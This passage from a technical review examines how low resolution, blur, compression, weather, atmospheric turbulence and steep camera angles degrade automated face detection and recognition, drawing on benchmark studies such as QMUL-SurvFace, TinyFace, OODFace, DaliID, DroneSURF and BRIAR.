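If the system were set to raise false alarms for 1% of strangers, it would have found about 3% of the wanted faces. Even with false alarms for almost a third of strangers, it missed nearly three-quarters of the wanted faces.

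In the two tests with 100 people on the watchlist, faces photographed from 100 to 150 m away were far easier to recognise than those from ordinary surveillance cameras. This fits the formula, which gives 78 to 117 pixels for the Colorado students' faces. But the Colorado images all come from one camera at one spot, while QMUL-SurvFace mixes many cameras, so resolution doesn't explain the whole gap.

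In QMUL-SurvFace, the width of a face in pixels did not reliably predict whether a network would find it. At an FPIR of 30%, CentreFace found 32.9% of the wanted faces that were at most 20 pixels wide and 25.0% of the wider ones, while SphereFace found 13.9% of the smaller faces and 26.2% of the wider ones. Below a certain size, pose, blur and lighting probably matter as much as a few more pixels.

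The newest scores on this benchmark look worse than the old ones. Dilaver and Riggan report a rank-1 accuracy of about 20% and a TPIR of about 14% at an FPIR of 30%. Networks have improved so much elsewhere since 2018 that the drop probably comes from a difference in scoring, such as whether a hit has to be in first place or only in the top 20. The two sets of figures therefore can't be used to measure progress, but neither suggests that the problem is close to solved.

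### Shrunken photographs

Small face images reliably labeled with the person's name are scarce, so many researchers make their own by shrinking sharp photographs. These shrunken images differ in at least three ways from images of faces that were small when filmed (native low resolution).

- **Noise.** Every pixel on a sensor has some random error. Shrinking a face from 112 to 16 pixels by averaging merges 49 pixels into one, which cuts independent random errors to about a seventh. A native small face gets no such averaging.
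- **Lens blur.** Suppose the lens smears each point over two pixels. On a face with 4 pixels between the eyes, that is half the gap. Shrinking a sharp photograph shrinks the smear along with the face.
- **Compression.** The common JPEG format compresses an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. On a native face 16 pixels wide, a single block can hold an eye and much of the cheek, and the compression discards detail that the face cannot spare. In a large photograph the same damage affects only a small patch of skin.

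In the table above, CentreFace did better on shrunken web photographs than on surveillance faces of the same average size, but only barely at an FPIR of 10%. The comparison is only rough because the two tests also differed in their people, poses and training images.

In a more direct test, Luevano and colleagues trained one compact network on full-size web photographs and trained copies of it on photographs that they had shrunk and enlarged again. They tested all of the networks on shrunken photographs and on TinyFace. The TinyFace scores are mean average precision, which is high when all the gallery images of the right person are near the top of the ranked list.

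| Training photographs | Accuracy on shrunken photographs | TinyFace, first aligner | TinyFace, second aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 78.9% | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| Shrunk to 56 pixels | 80.3% | 54.7% | 49.3% |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 80.7% | 49.3% | 48.5% |

The 28-pixel version performed best on shrunken photographs, so a developer relying on that artificial test would have chosen it. But on the native low-resolution faces of TinyFace, with the first aligner, it came last, below even the network trained without any shrunken faces.

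The team mainly blames the missing blur, noise and compression, reasoning that all the networks used the same aligner. But with the second aligner, the 28-pixel version beat the full-size one, so alignment affects the ranking as well as the overall level, which weakens this argument. The 56-pixel version was best with either aligner.

A network trained on images with artificial blur, noise and compression scored 53.7% on TinyFace with the first aligner, slightly below the 54.7% from plain shrinking to 56 pixels. But this network also took 32-pixel images directly instead of enlarged ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added blur, noise and compression.

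### Trying to restore the detail

Super-resolution software enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail, but it cannot recover what the camera did not record. As Dilaver and Riggan point out, many different sharp faces would shrink to the same small image. The software selects one of them based on the faces in its training set.

Cheng and colleagues used five super-resolution networks to enlarge the faces in QMUL-SurvFace fourfold before passing them to the five recognition networks. No sharp versions of the surveillance faces exist, so the super-resolution networks had to learn from web photographs and shrunken copies of them. The enlargement generally made recognition slightly worse. CentreFace's TPIR at an FPIR of 30% fell from 27.3% to between 25.0% and 25.6%. When the researchers trained CentreFace together with a super-resolution network, the best combination reached 26.7%, still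 below the result without enlargement. Only VggFace improved, from 5.1% to at most 6.2%. It was the weakest recogniser and expects larger input images than the others.

The researchers give three likely reasons. The super-resolution networks had learned to minimise the average error per pixel, which favours smooth faces over distinctive ones. They were trained on web photographs, which look different from surveillance footage. They also added artefacts. Training on web photographs cannot be the whole explanation, because super-resolution barely helped on shrunken web photographs either. The best of three networks raised CentreFace's TPIR on those photographs from 39.9% to 40.0%, and the other two lowered it to about 26%.

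In *Meet-in-the-middle*, doubling the size of the far faces in SCface raised one network's rank-1 accuracy from 39.8% to 41.2%, but enlarging them eightfold cut it to 27.7%. Restoration methods have since become more sophisticated, but in 2026 a super-resolution network that Luevano and colleagues trained to preserve identity still lowered accuracy on TinyFace.

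## Blur, weather and light

In *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images*, Li, Flynn and colleagues (2018) class a face of 110 × 90 pixels as low quality because it is so blurred, even though it is far larger than any in TinyFace. Outdoors, poor focus, movement and compression remove detail, while weather and sunlight change the contrast of a face or hide parts of it. These causes are linked. Under a dark sky, for example, the camera exposes each frame for longer, which blurs anyone who is walking.

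### The blur model

In a sharp image, the light from one point on the face lands on one pixel. In a blurred image it spreads over several. The blur kernel describes how it spreads: it is a small grid of weights that add up to 1. Sliding the kernel k over the sharp image f, and replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, gives the blurred image. This operation is called convolution. The sensor then adds noise n, so the recorded image g is

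g(x, y) = Σ k(i, j) × f(x − i, y − j) + n(x, y)

where the sum runs over all cells (i, j) of the kernel.

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) simulates horizontal movement with a kernel that has equal weights along its middle row and zeros elsewhere. If the row is three pixels long, each weight is 1/3. Suppose a thin crease in the skin gives the pixel values 200, 200, 200, 50, 200, 200, 200. After blurring, they are 200, 200, 150, 150, 150, 200, 200. The crease is three times as wide and has a third of the contrast, so noise hides it more easily.

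Software can try to reverse the convolution, but it cannot recover all the detail. This kernel turns stripes that repeat every three pixels into an even grey whatever their contrast, so their original contrast cannot be worked out from the blurred image. Reversing the blur also amplifies the noise.

A single kernel applies the same motion to the whole face, but people nod, turn and talk as they walk. *Motion deblurring of faces* (2018) points out that artificial kernels cannot capture such movement, and averages successive video frames instead.

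### Focus, movement and compression

A lens focuses at one distance, and a point nearer or further away spreads into a disc. The size of the disc depends on the width of the lens opening:

smear at the face = width of opening × distance from the plane of focus ÷ focus distance

*Face Detection on Surveillance Images* (Nouyed and Guo, 2019) lists the Colorado camera's 800 mm lens as f/5.6, which means an opening of up to 800 ÷ 5.6 = 143 mm. If the lens is focused at 100 m, the blur on a student's face at 105 m is 143 × 5 ÷ 100, or about 7 mm, which is 11% of the 63 mm between the eyes. At 150 m the blur would be 71 mm, more than the distance between the eyes. A 4 mm security lens with a 2 mm opening, focused at 10 m, blurs a face at 5 m by only 1 mm. The long lens needed to put enough pixels on a distant face therefore requires much more careful focusing than the short one.

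The length of the motion blur is the person's speed multiplied by the exposure time. The table shows this for a person walking across the view at 1.4 m/s. The last column assumes that full sun requires an exposure of 1/1000 s and that the aperture stays the same.

| Exposure | Movement | Share of the distance between the eyes | Light needed, compared with full sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 s | 1.4 mm | 2% | all of it |
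| 1/250 s | 5.6 mm | 9% | a quarter |
| 1/100 s | 14 mm | 22% | a tenth |
| 1/50 s | 28 mm | 44% | a twentieth |

The smear covers the same share of the eye distance however far away the person is. At 1/50 s it is about 52 pixels long on a Colorado face and about 4 on the small face from the security camera, which is 44% of the eye distance on both. Someone who walks straight towards the camera barely shifts sideways in the image, so a camera pointed along a path captures sharper images of faces than one pointed across it.

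Dusk and cloud cause blur because a camera needs a longer exposure to collect enough light. If 1/1000 s is enough in full sun, at roughly 100,000 lux, then a heavily overcast day with perhaps 5,000 lux calls for 1/50 s. A lit street at night may have only 10 lux, which would call for ten seconds. A camera that films 25 frames a second can expose each one for at most 1/25 s, so it has to amplify the signal, which amplifies the noise too. A wider lens opening would let in more light, but it would also blur anyone out of focus more. An operator can therefore trade blur for noise, but can't remove both without adding light.

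Compression works differently. To save data, a video encoder typically predicts each block of pixels from earlier frames and stores only a rough version of the difference. A still background costs almost nothing, while a moving face needs a lot of data and loses detail if the limit is low. Falling snow and sensor noise also change from frame to frame and use up data. No fixed kernel describes this loss, because it depends on what else is in the picture. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, from 2017, describes compression as a second loss of resolution, after the one that the optics impose. More recent slides from NIST still list compression and motion blur as challenges, but add that video offers many frames. One of them may catch the person standing still. (Turbulent air is another source of blur, mainly at long range.)

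### What weather and sun do to a face

**Rain and snow.** A raindrop 2 mm wide falls at about 6.5 m/s. It draws a translucent streak 13 cm long during a 1/50 s exposure, and one of less than 1 cm at 1/1000 s. The streaks add sharp edges that aren't part of the face. Rain further away merges into a haze. *Degradation-Agnostic Statistical Facial Feature Transformation for Blind Face Restoration in Adverse Weather* (Son and Kim, 2025) points out that a picture taken in heavy rain therefore usually combines streaks, haze and blur. Snowflakes fall more slowly, but they are bigger and opaque. A 5 mm flake one metre from the camera blocks 5 cm of a face ten metres away, which is most of the space between the eyes.

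**Fog.** Droplets scatter some of the light from the face out of its path and scatter daylight into the lens. The standard model is

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the brightness of a point in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, and I the brightness the camera records. The transmission t is the share of light that gets through over the distance d, and β measures how thick the fog is. If visibility is the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, β is about 3 divided by visibility.

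Fog with a visibility of 200 m lets through 86% of the light from a face 10 m away, but only 22% from a face 100 m away. If an eyebrow has a brightness value of 80, skin 180 and the fog 220, a camera 100 m away records the eyebrow as about 189 and the skin as about 211. The difference shrinks from 100 to 22. Software can stretch the contrast again, but this also amplifies the noise. At 10 m the difference is still 86, so a camera above a shop door should cope with fog that would make a telephoto camera's images of distant faces nearly unusable.

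**Sun and glare.** Direct sun casts hard shadows from the brow, the nose and the brim of a cap. If the camera exposes for the bright pavement, the eyes may be too dark to see. If it exposes for the eyes, the sunlit cheek may exceed the largest value the image can store, usually 255. For example, doubling the brightness of two skin tones with values of 140 and 180 turns both into 255, so the difference between them is lost. When the sun shines into the lens, stray light spreads across the picture and lowers contrast much as fog does.

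A water drop on the camera lens acts as a small lens itself and blurs part of the picture. Unlike a rain streak, it stays in the same place between frames, so recording more frames helps only if the person moves out from behind it.

**Clothing.** Nouyed and Guo mention winter caps, fur jackets and sunglasses in the Colorado pictures. Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues (2016), in *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?*, measured the effect of such items by painting black shapes over probe photographs from LFW. In closed-set recognition with a gallery of 4,249 people, the best of their three networks had a rank-1 accuracy of 77.1% on uncovered faces. Accuracy fell to 52.5% with everything below the nose covered, as by a scarf, to 31.2% with sunglasses, and to 6.8% with the eyes and eyebrows hidden. Today's networks are far better, so the order of these results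 probably matters more than the figures. A low cap that shades the eyes may reduce accuracy more than a scarf.

### Recognition of blurred faces

Nearly all the measurements use artificial blur, usually made with a Gaussian kernel, whose weights follow a bell curve with a width, σ, given in pixels. Karahan and colleagues found all three of their networks very sensitive to this blur. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition* (2017) reports the same for verification with four networks, but only a limited effect from compression.

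Networks have become more tolerant of blur since then, but heavy blur still greatly reduces their accuracy. Narayan and Patel blurred the probes in verification tests of FaceMoE, their 2026 system. On LFW, accuracy was 99.75% without blur, 99.71% at σ = 1 and 76.53% at σ = 5. On AgeDB-30, whose same-person pairs are photographs taken decades apart, it fell from 97.45% to 55.90%, where guessing would give 50%. JPEG compression to a quality of 30% lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on either set.

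Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, also went up to σ = 5, yet recognition held up much better. They compared blurred probes with sharp gallery images from MORPH, a large set of portraits taken under fairly controlled conditions. Even at the strongest blur, the ArcFace network put the wrong person first in little more than 1% of searches for women, and less often for men. (They call this a false positive identification rate, but everyone was in the gallery, so it is a rank-1 error rate.)

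Much of the gap between the two results probably comes from image size. Bhatta and colleagues' photographs were 224 pixels wide and were reduced to 112 for the network, so a blur of σ = 5 in the original was only about σ = 2.5 at the network's input. Narayan and Patel probably blurred crops that were already 112 pixels wide. The eyes are about 35 pixels apart in ArcFace's standard crop, so these blurs can be roughly converted into exposure times. At 1/50 s, a walker's motion blur is about 16 pixels long in the crop and has the same standard deviation as a Gaussian blur with σ = 4.5. By that measure, the milder test resembles a person crossing the view at an exposure of 1/100 s, and the harsher one resembles the same movement at 1/50 s. Horizontal motion blur should do less damage than Gaussian blur of the same width, because it leaves horizontal lines such as the eyebrows and mouth fairly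 sharp.

Bhatta and colleagues also found that blur lowered the similarity scores between two images of the same person but hardly changed the highest score from a stranger. This happened even with AdaFace and MagFace, two networks whose training takes image quality into account. With a fixed threshold, blur should therefore cause misses long before it causes false alarms.

Cuellar and colleagues tested this with a match threshold and a gallery of 167 artificial faces that they generated. They searched the gallery with 83 faces that were enrolled and 84 that were not, and repeated the whole procedure 256 times. Their strongest motion blur was 100 pixels long, on images where the eyes are roughly 250 pixels apart, which is close to the blur of the walker at 1/50 s. Blur and low resolution raised the miss rate most, and changes in brightness and contrast raised it less. False positives were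 most common when the images were close to their original quality, but low contrast or high brightness, which can occur in fog and glare, could also produce many.

This experiment probably understates the misses, because each enrolled probe was an edited copy of the gallery picture. The expression, age and hairstyle were the same in both, which never happens on a street. Asian and Black women had higher miss rates than other groups, and the gaps grew as the images got worse.

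Blurred probes may keep some useful information even when their scores are too low to trust. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) checked where the other photographs of the top-ranked person appeared in the search results. These should also be near the top if the match is right, but scattered down the list if the likeness was due only to expression or lighting. With good probes, and equal numbers of searches for enrolled people and strangers, a second photograph in second place meant about an 85% chance that the person in the probe was enrolled. The pattern held at a blur of σ = 5 with recent networks, but not with FaceNet, from 2015. The full method needs four photographs of each person, which many watchlists won't have.

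There is much less evidence on real blur than on artificial blur. A real blurred frame comes without a sharp version for comparison, and benchmarks rarely record the exposure time, so researchers can't easily tell how blurred a face is or what the score would have been without the blur. Li and colleagues add that real images can combine blur, low resolution, compression and noise, while artificial tests typically apply one at a time.

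For *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 5,004 faces by day and night from three widely used surveillance cameras. These cameras switch on a face enhancement mode in poor conditions, which may make a face look better but add invented detail. When that happens, neither the blur model nor a test on blurred photographs represents the image that reaches the recognition software. Jiang and colleagues label the low-light images, but they asked people to rate picture quality and did not measure recognition. They also removed faces smaller than 96 × 96 pixels and those with heavy accidental occlusion.

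### Detection in real bad weather

The best-known test on photographs of real weather measures whether software detects a face, not whether it recognises the person. For *Pushing the Limits of Unconstrained Face Detection* (2018), Nada, Sindagi and colleagues searched the web with phrases such as "rain + faces" and collected 628 images with rain, 680 with snow, 442 with haze, 517 with blur, 612 with difficult lighting and 95 with drops or dirt on the lens or a window in the way. They also included 3,450 images with no human face, to provoke false detections.

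Nada and colleagues ran four detectors trained on WIDER FACE, a large set of web photographs, and scored them by average precision, which is 1 for a detector that finds every face and reports nothing else. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. Leaving out the pictures without faces raised them by only 0.03 to 0.04, so the main difficulty was detecting the faces themselves. Every condition lowered performance, with haze and lens obstructions lowering it the most. Snow lowered it more than rain, which they attributed to flakes covering more of the face.

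That ranking is weaker than it looks. The results for each condition are available only as curves, and the lens category has just 95 images. The haze and rain photographs show different people at different distances, and there are no clear-weather pictures of the same scenes for comparison. The annotators marked only "recognizable" faces, so a face completely hidden by fog did not count as a miss.

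Nada and colleagues also added artificial rain, snow, blur, lighting changes and lens dirt to the WIDER FACE photographs and trained three of the detectors on them. The detectors' scores on the real pictures rose by 0.02 to 0.04. Simulated weather evidently resembles real weather in some ways, but training on it closed only a small part of the gap. The researchers could not simulate haze because the formula requires the distance to every point in the picture, which web photographs don't include.

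### Simulated weather and recognition

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested recognition directly. It applied 20 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, to LFW and two other sets of web images, then ran verification with 19 freely available networks. The researchers located and aligned the faces for these networks using the clean photographs, so the scores don't include detection errors. The study also tested three commercial services, which had to find the faces themselves. The table gives results on LFW, averaged over the five levels.

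| Effect | AdaFace | Range of the 19 networks | "No face" from Aliyun / iFlytek / Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 98.2–99.8% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Fog | 91.0% | 83.6–93.4% | 44% / 7% / 17% |
| Snow | 98.8% | 87.2–98.8% | 24% / 13% / 14% |
| Spatter on the lens | 98.8% | 89.2–98.9% | 12% / 3% / 3% |
| Changed contrast | 99.1% | 83.8–99.1% | 35% / 18% / 5% |
| Missed focus | 87.3% | 79.7–94.3% | 10% / 1% / 6% |
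| Motion blur | 94.1% | 87.7–96.4% | 4% / 1% / 1% |
| Shot noise, as in low light | 86.7% | 70.2–93.0% | 94% / 85% / 63% |
| JPEG compression | 99.5% | 95.4–99.5% | 1% / 0% / 0% |

A fall from 99.8% to 91.0% means about fifty times as many errors. For the commercial services, detection was often the bigger problem. In fog, Aliyun's service was right 99.2% of the time when it accepted the images, but only 55.3% of the time when rejected images were counted as errors.

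Accuracy on clean photographs poorly predicted accuracy on degraded ones. TopoFR, published in 2024, beat an older ArcFace network on the clean set by 99.78% to 99.50%, but averaged 92.5% over all 20 effects, against ArcFace's 95.2%. Missed focus pushed 18 of the 19 networks below 90%, which contradicts Kang and colleagues' claim that sensor problems, among which they include missed focus, cause negligible loss for most networks.

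The severity levels are arbitrary, so the table shows only that the simulated fog was worse than the simulated snow, not that fog is worse than snow on a real street. The simulated fog may also be unrealistic. Every part of a face is practically the same distance from the camera, so by the scattering formula real fog should lower the contrast of the whole face evenly. AdaFace performed well with changed contrast but much less well with fog. Kang and colleagues took the technique from ImageNet-C, a test for general object recognition, which simulates fog by laying a patchy, cloud-like pattern over the photograph. If their fog is similar, part of the drop in accuracy comes from the patches, and the test exaggerates the harm that real fog does to AdaFace.

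In other respects the simulation is too easy. It omits rain streaks and hard shadows, and it applies each effect separately to a large face from a web photograph. Its snow images lack the scarves, lowered heads and long exposures on dark afternoons that can accompany real snow.

### Why the effect of weather is hard to isolate

Fairly good but old evidence shows that weather harms face detection. There is only weak evidence of how much it harms recognition, because the main figures come from simulations. Son and Kim (2025) believed they were the first to try restoring faces photographed in bad weather.

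Plenty of outdoor footage contains bad weather, but it is of little use for measuring the effect of weather unless someone labels it and reports accuracy for each condition. Nada and colleagues compared face datasets and listed their own as containing rain, snow and haze. Among the others, they listed only WIDER FACE as containing rain, only the Colorado set as containing snow, and none as containing haze. Nouyed and Guo ran nine detectors on the Colorado pictures but reported one result for all weather together. BRIAR's weather records would in principle allow a comparison between conditions. NIST planned outdoor scenes with directional lighting for the 2024 round of its video test, which would help measure the effect of hard shadows but not of rain or fog.

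Weather labels alone would not show how much the weather itself affects accuracy. On a snowy day people wear hats and scarves, look down at the ice and walk at a different pace, and the light is different, so falling snow may contribute little to any drop in accuracy. Accuracy can also be higher on a cloudy or snowy day. Cloud removes hard shadows, so an overcast day may give better face images than a sunny one if there is still enough light for a short exposure. If the gallery picture and the probe come from the same snowy day, the same hat appears in both and can make the match easier.

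The number of days is another limit. The Colorado camera recorded on 20 days, and only some had snow. Even thousands of faces from three snowy days would cover only three days' light and crowds. BRIAR's volunteers come for up to four hours, so most probably appear in only one kind of weather, and comparing rain with sun would largely mean comparing different people.

A better-controlled experiment would film the same volunteers in the same clothes at the same spot in several kinds of weather, and record the light level and exposure time of every frame. Researchers could then distinguish faces covered by snow from faces blurred because of low light. This distinction matters to camera operators because they can fix blur caused by low light by adding a lamp.

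## Long distances, high cameras and turbulent air

Over several hundred metres, turbulent air distorts the image of a face, even on a clear, bright day. Better lighting and shorter exposures only partly help. Operators who film from far away also often put the camera on a roof or a drone, where it can capture hair and foreheads instead of faces.

### How air distorts a face

On a sunny day the ground heats the air just above it, and this air rises and mixes with cooler air. Warm air bends light slightly less than cool air does. A difference of 1 °C changes the refractive index, a measure of this bending, by only about one part in a million, but light from a distant face passes through many warm and cool pockets, and the small deflections add up. *Object Recognition in Atmospheric Turbulence Scenes* (2022) describes the resulting distortion as ripples and waves that vary across the picture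 and over time.

If pockets of warmer and cooler air tilt a ray of light by ten millionths of a radian, the point it seems to come from shifts by 5 mm at a distance of 500 m (500 m × 0.00001). Light from the two eyes starts 63 mm apart and passes through partly different air, so one eye can appear to move up while the other moves sideways. This distorts the face in the image, and the distortion changes from moment to moment as the wind carries the pockets along.

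Pockets smaller than the lens opening cause blur, because they bend the light entering different parts of the lens in different directions. Robbins and Boult, in *On the Effect of Atmospheric Turbulence in the Feature Space*, describe frame number k of a video as

I_k = D_k(H_k(I)) + n_k

where I is the clear image, H_k warps it, D_k blurs it and n_k is sensor noise. Ordinary defocus spreads every point of a flat picture in the same way, but here both the warp and the blur vary across the face and from frame to frame. With a video, software can compare frames to estimate the true shape of the face. With only one picture this is much harder, as *Learning to Restore a Single Face Image Degraded by Atmospheric Turbulence* (2020) points out.

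### Turbulence strength and the lens

Physicists measure the strength of turbulence with a quantity called Cn². If two points in the air are r metres apart, the average squared difference between their refractive indices is

Cn² × r^(2/3)

Near the ground, Cn², which measures how strongly the air's refractive index fluctuates, is very roughly 10⁻¹⁵ in calm conditions and 10⁻¹³ or more above sunlit asphalt. At 10⁻¹⁴, the refractive index at two points 10 cm apart typically differs by about 0.00000005, equivalent to a temperature difference of a twentieth of a degree.

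The Fried parameter, r0, combines this strength with the distance. It is roughly the width of lens opening above which the air limits sharpness more than the lens does. For light from a point at distance L, with equally strong turbulence all along the path,

r0 = (0.16 × k² × Cn² × L)^(−3/5), with k = 2π ÷ wavelength

A smaller r0 means stronger turbulence. The ratio D/r0, where D is the diameter of the lens opening, measures how much turbulence degrades the image compared with what the lens could achieve in still air. The table shows the formula's results for green light and the 143 mm opening of the Colorado telephoto lens. The smear is the approximate width over which the air spreads one point on the face during a long exposure, calculated as wavelength × L ÷ r0.

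| Distance | r0 at Cn² = 10⁻¹⁴ | D/r0 | Smear | r0 at Cn² = 10⁻¹³ | D/r0 | Smear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 160 mm | 0.9 | under 1 mm | 41 mm | 3.5 | 1 mm |
| 300 m | 84 mm | 1.7 | 2 mm | 21 mm | 6.8 | 8 mm |
| 650 m | 53 mm | 2.7 | 7 mm | 13 mm | 11 | 27 mm |
| 1,000 m | 41 mm | 3.5 | 14 mm | 10 mm | 14 | 54 mm |

Doubling the distance triples the smear, because the light crosses more air and the same angular blur covers more of the face. In the worst case in the table, light from one point on the face spreads across most of the gap between the eyes. Labels such as "strong turbulence" therefore mean little unless the distance is also given. In *Assessing the Effect of Atmospheric Turbulence on Long-Range Face Recognition Accuracy*, Jain (2023) chose values for weak, moderate and strong turbulence at two distances, 300 m and 500 m.

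A longer lens cannot remove the blur caused by turbulence because it magnifies the blur along with the face. At 300 m, the Colorado camera would put about 39 pixels between the eyes, and the stronger turbulence in the table would spread each point over about five pixels. A lens twice as long would put 78 pixels between the eyes but spread each point over ten, so the blur would still be about an eighth of the distance between the eyes. A wider lens opening collects more light but adds little detail once it exceeds r0. A short exposure makes each frame sharper by freezing the wobble, but the face is still warped.

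Turbulence blurs the image more when it is near the lens than when it is near the face, much as text stays readable under tracing paper laid on the page but not through tracing paper held in front of the eye. Because turbulence is usually weaker higher above hot ground, a camera on a tower should get a sharper picture than one at street level, though from a less convenient angle.

### How networks misread turbulence

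Robbins and Boult studied how turbulence affects embeddings by applying simulated turbulence to Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and two other sets of web photographs. They used 20 strengths, with D/r0 from 0.25 to 5. Verification accuracy fell from 91.1% at a D/r0 of 1 to 62.0% at a D/r0 of 4, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers used MagFace, which trains a network to give good images long embeddings and poor images short ones. The network compares faces by the direction of their embeddings, which is separate from the length. When the researchers added Gaussian blur, the embeddings became steadily shorter, as they should. With turbulence, they became shorter up to a D/r0 (a measure of turbulence strength) of about 1.5, then grew again until about 3, while accuracy kept falling. Software that uses embedding length to pick the best frame from a video could therefore pick a badly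 distorted one.

Above 1.5, the embeddings of different people also moved into the same region of the 512-dimensional space. Activity maps showed that the network responded strongly to warped eyebrows, hairlines and mouths. Robbins and Boult conclude that the network treats the distortions as features of the person, an error they call "feature defection".

The type of error turbulence causes depends on the gallery. If both images are distorted by turbulence, as when investigators try to link two long-range sightings, different people look alike and false matches become likely. If the gallery contains sharp photographs, turbulence makes the probes less similar to everyone in it, including the right person. The study found that distances to other people's sharp photographs stayed large, so searches against a watchlist of good portraits should mostly produce misses.

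The figure of 1.5 comes from one network trained on web photographs and from simulated turbulence, which Robbins and Boult admit they had no real measurements to check against, so it isn't a general limit for cameras. The ratio also compares the smear with the sharpness of the lens, not the size of the face, so with the Colorado lens 1.5 means a smear of about 2 mm at 300 m but 6 mm at 1,000 m. Bhatta and colleagues nevertheless used 1.5 as the setting for turbulent probes in their 2025 study of how to tell whether a person is in the gallery.

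### Web photographs through 770 metres of air

Nikhal (2023) notes in *Weakly Supervised Face and Whole Body Recognition in Turbulent Environments* that researchers rely on simulation because they lack large sets of matching clear and turbulent pictures. In *DaliID*, Robbins, Bertocco and Boult (2023) made such pairs using real turbulence. They displayed the photographs from LFW and from CFP, a set of frontal and profile pictures, on three outdoor televisions. They filmed the screens from 770 m away with an 800 mm lens and a 1.4× adapter, and kept twelve captures of each photograph.

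Two video frames of the same photograph, taken a thirtieth of a second apart, gave noticeably different embeddings. Since the face in the photograph could not move or change expression, the researchers attribute the difference to turbulent air.

The table gives verification accuracy for three systems trained on the same 4 million web images. DaliFace is the team's own system, and its training included simulated turbulence.

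| Test | ArcFace | AdaFace | DaliFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, original photographs | 99.83% | 99.80% | 99.83% |
| LFW, one of the two re-photographed | 87.80% | 89.20% | 93.91% |
| LFW, both re-photographed | 84.65% | 86.10% | 88.15% |
| CFP, original photographs | 99.19% | 99.17% | 99.27% |
| CFP, one of the two re-photographed | 78.12% | 79.87% | 83.21% |
| CFP, both re-photographed | 71.17% | 72.57% | 74.61% |

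AdaFace made about 54 times as many errors as on the original LFW pairs when one photograph in each pair was shown on a screen and re-photographed from a long distance. The people, poses and lighting were the same, so the extra errors must come from the screen, the air and the camera. Filming the same screens from a few metres away would show how much was due to the air alone, but the published comparison uses only the original files and the long-distance captures.

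The results also suggest that a turned head reduces accuracy much more when the image is poor. On the original photographs, AdaFace scored less than one percentage point lower on CFP's frontal-profile pairs than on LFW. When one photograph in each pair was seen through 770 m of air, the gap was more than nine points. The two sets contain different people, so pose may not explain the whole difference.

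Robbins and colleagues also tested real faces, in a government dataset with 1,219 probe images taken from up to 500 m away. The gallery held one good photograph each of 375 people. AdaFace ranked the right person first for 50.0% of the probes and DaliFace for 56.9%. At a false match rate of 1%, AdaFace accepted 58.2% of same-person comparisons and DaliFace 63.7%. The probe images probably had small, moving faces at awkward angles as well as turbulence, whereas a photograph on a television stays still and well lit.

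### The view from above

How steeply a camera points down depends on its height and distance from the person. A camera 10 m above someone's head points down only slightly at a horizontal distance of 100 m, but at 30 degrees from 17 m and 50 degrees from 8 m. Steep views are therefore mainly a problem for ceiling cameras at close range and for drones.

When a camera looks down at 50 degrees, a nose that sticks out 2 cm hides 2.4 cm of the face below its tip, including much of the mouth. A 7 cm cap brim hides 4 cm of the face below it at 30 degrees and 8 cm at 50 degrees, which is enough to cover the eyes. The height of the face in the picture also shrinks to 64% at 50 degrees, but the distance between the eyes stays the same, so a face can meet a requirement for interocular distance and still lack the parts that a network needs.

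Small differences in camera height can matter indoors. In its 2015 video test, NIST compared cameras 1.83 m and 2.44 m above the floor, filming people in a queue at a sports arena. For someone 2 m from the camera whose face is 1.6 m above the floor, the extra height increases the downward viewing angle from about 7 to 23 degrees. With 480 people in the gallery, the higher camera increased the miss rate of 3M Cogent's software from 43% to 63% and Rank One's from 43% to 55%. NEC's rose only from 13% to 15%, so a buyer could partly avoid the problem by choosing software that is less sensitive to camera height.

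Drones add movement and changing distance to the steep angle. In *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) call DroneSURF the most realistic dataset for recognising faces from the air. It has 200 videos of 58 people, with 786,000 marked faces in 411,000 frames. Some videos show people cooperating with the drone, and others show people under covert surveillance.

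VGGFace, an early deep network, scored 99.13% on LFW, 16.78% on DroneSURF's cooperative videos and 4.95% on its covert ones. Nguyen and colleagues present this as a drop in accuracy from ground to air, but part of the drop comes from the harder task. LFW tests verification, or whether two photos show the same person, while DroneSURF tests whether a network can identify a face among many people.

A later system reached 24.25% on the cooperative videos and 3.72% on the covert ones. When the researchers cropped the probe images carefully, the scores rose to 60.87% and 45.84%. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in finding and framing the faces, and a carefully cropped face was often clear enough to identify someone among a few dozen people. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison on the IJB-S drone footage, where the best closed-set rank-1 accuracy in the survey is 7.63%.

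These figures are weak evidence of how well current systems perform. Nguyen and colleagues found only one paper with results on DroneSURF and four on the IJB-S drone videos, and none of the methods dealt specifically with aerial views.

### BRIAR

The first four collections of BRIAR (Biometric Recognition at Altitude and Range) contain 475,000 images and 3,450 hours of video of 1,760 volunteers, according to *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset*. Of these volunteers, 587 were filmed only indoors and serve as distractors, who can make the gallery larger but never appear as outdoor probes. The collections include distances of up to 1,000 m and view angles of up to 50 degrees.

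The team recorded at three sites with different climates. The third collection took place in Tennessee in August and September 2022, with cameras up to 500 m away. The fourth took place in a Chicago suburb in January 2023, with rooftop cameras up to 720 m away looking across asphalt and grass. Cold and snow damaged several sensors there, and the weather kept staff from reaching some equipment to adjust or repair it. Some gaps and faults in the winter footage may therefore be due to broken equipment rather than the effect of snow on face images.

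BRIAR's weather records include Cn² readings for the time of each activity. Researchers could use these readings to compare accuracy on real people in weak and strong turbulence at the same distance, which is not possible with simulations or re-photographed screens. They would still have to account for differences between the volunteers, who are overwhelmingly white in the third and fourth collections.

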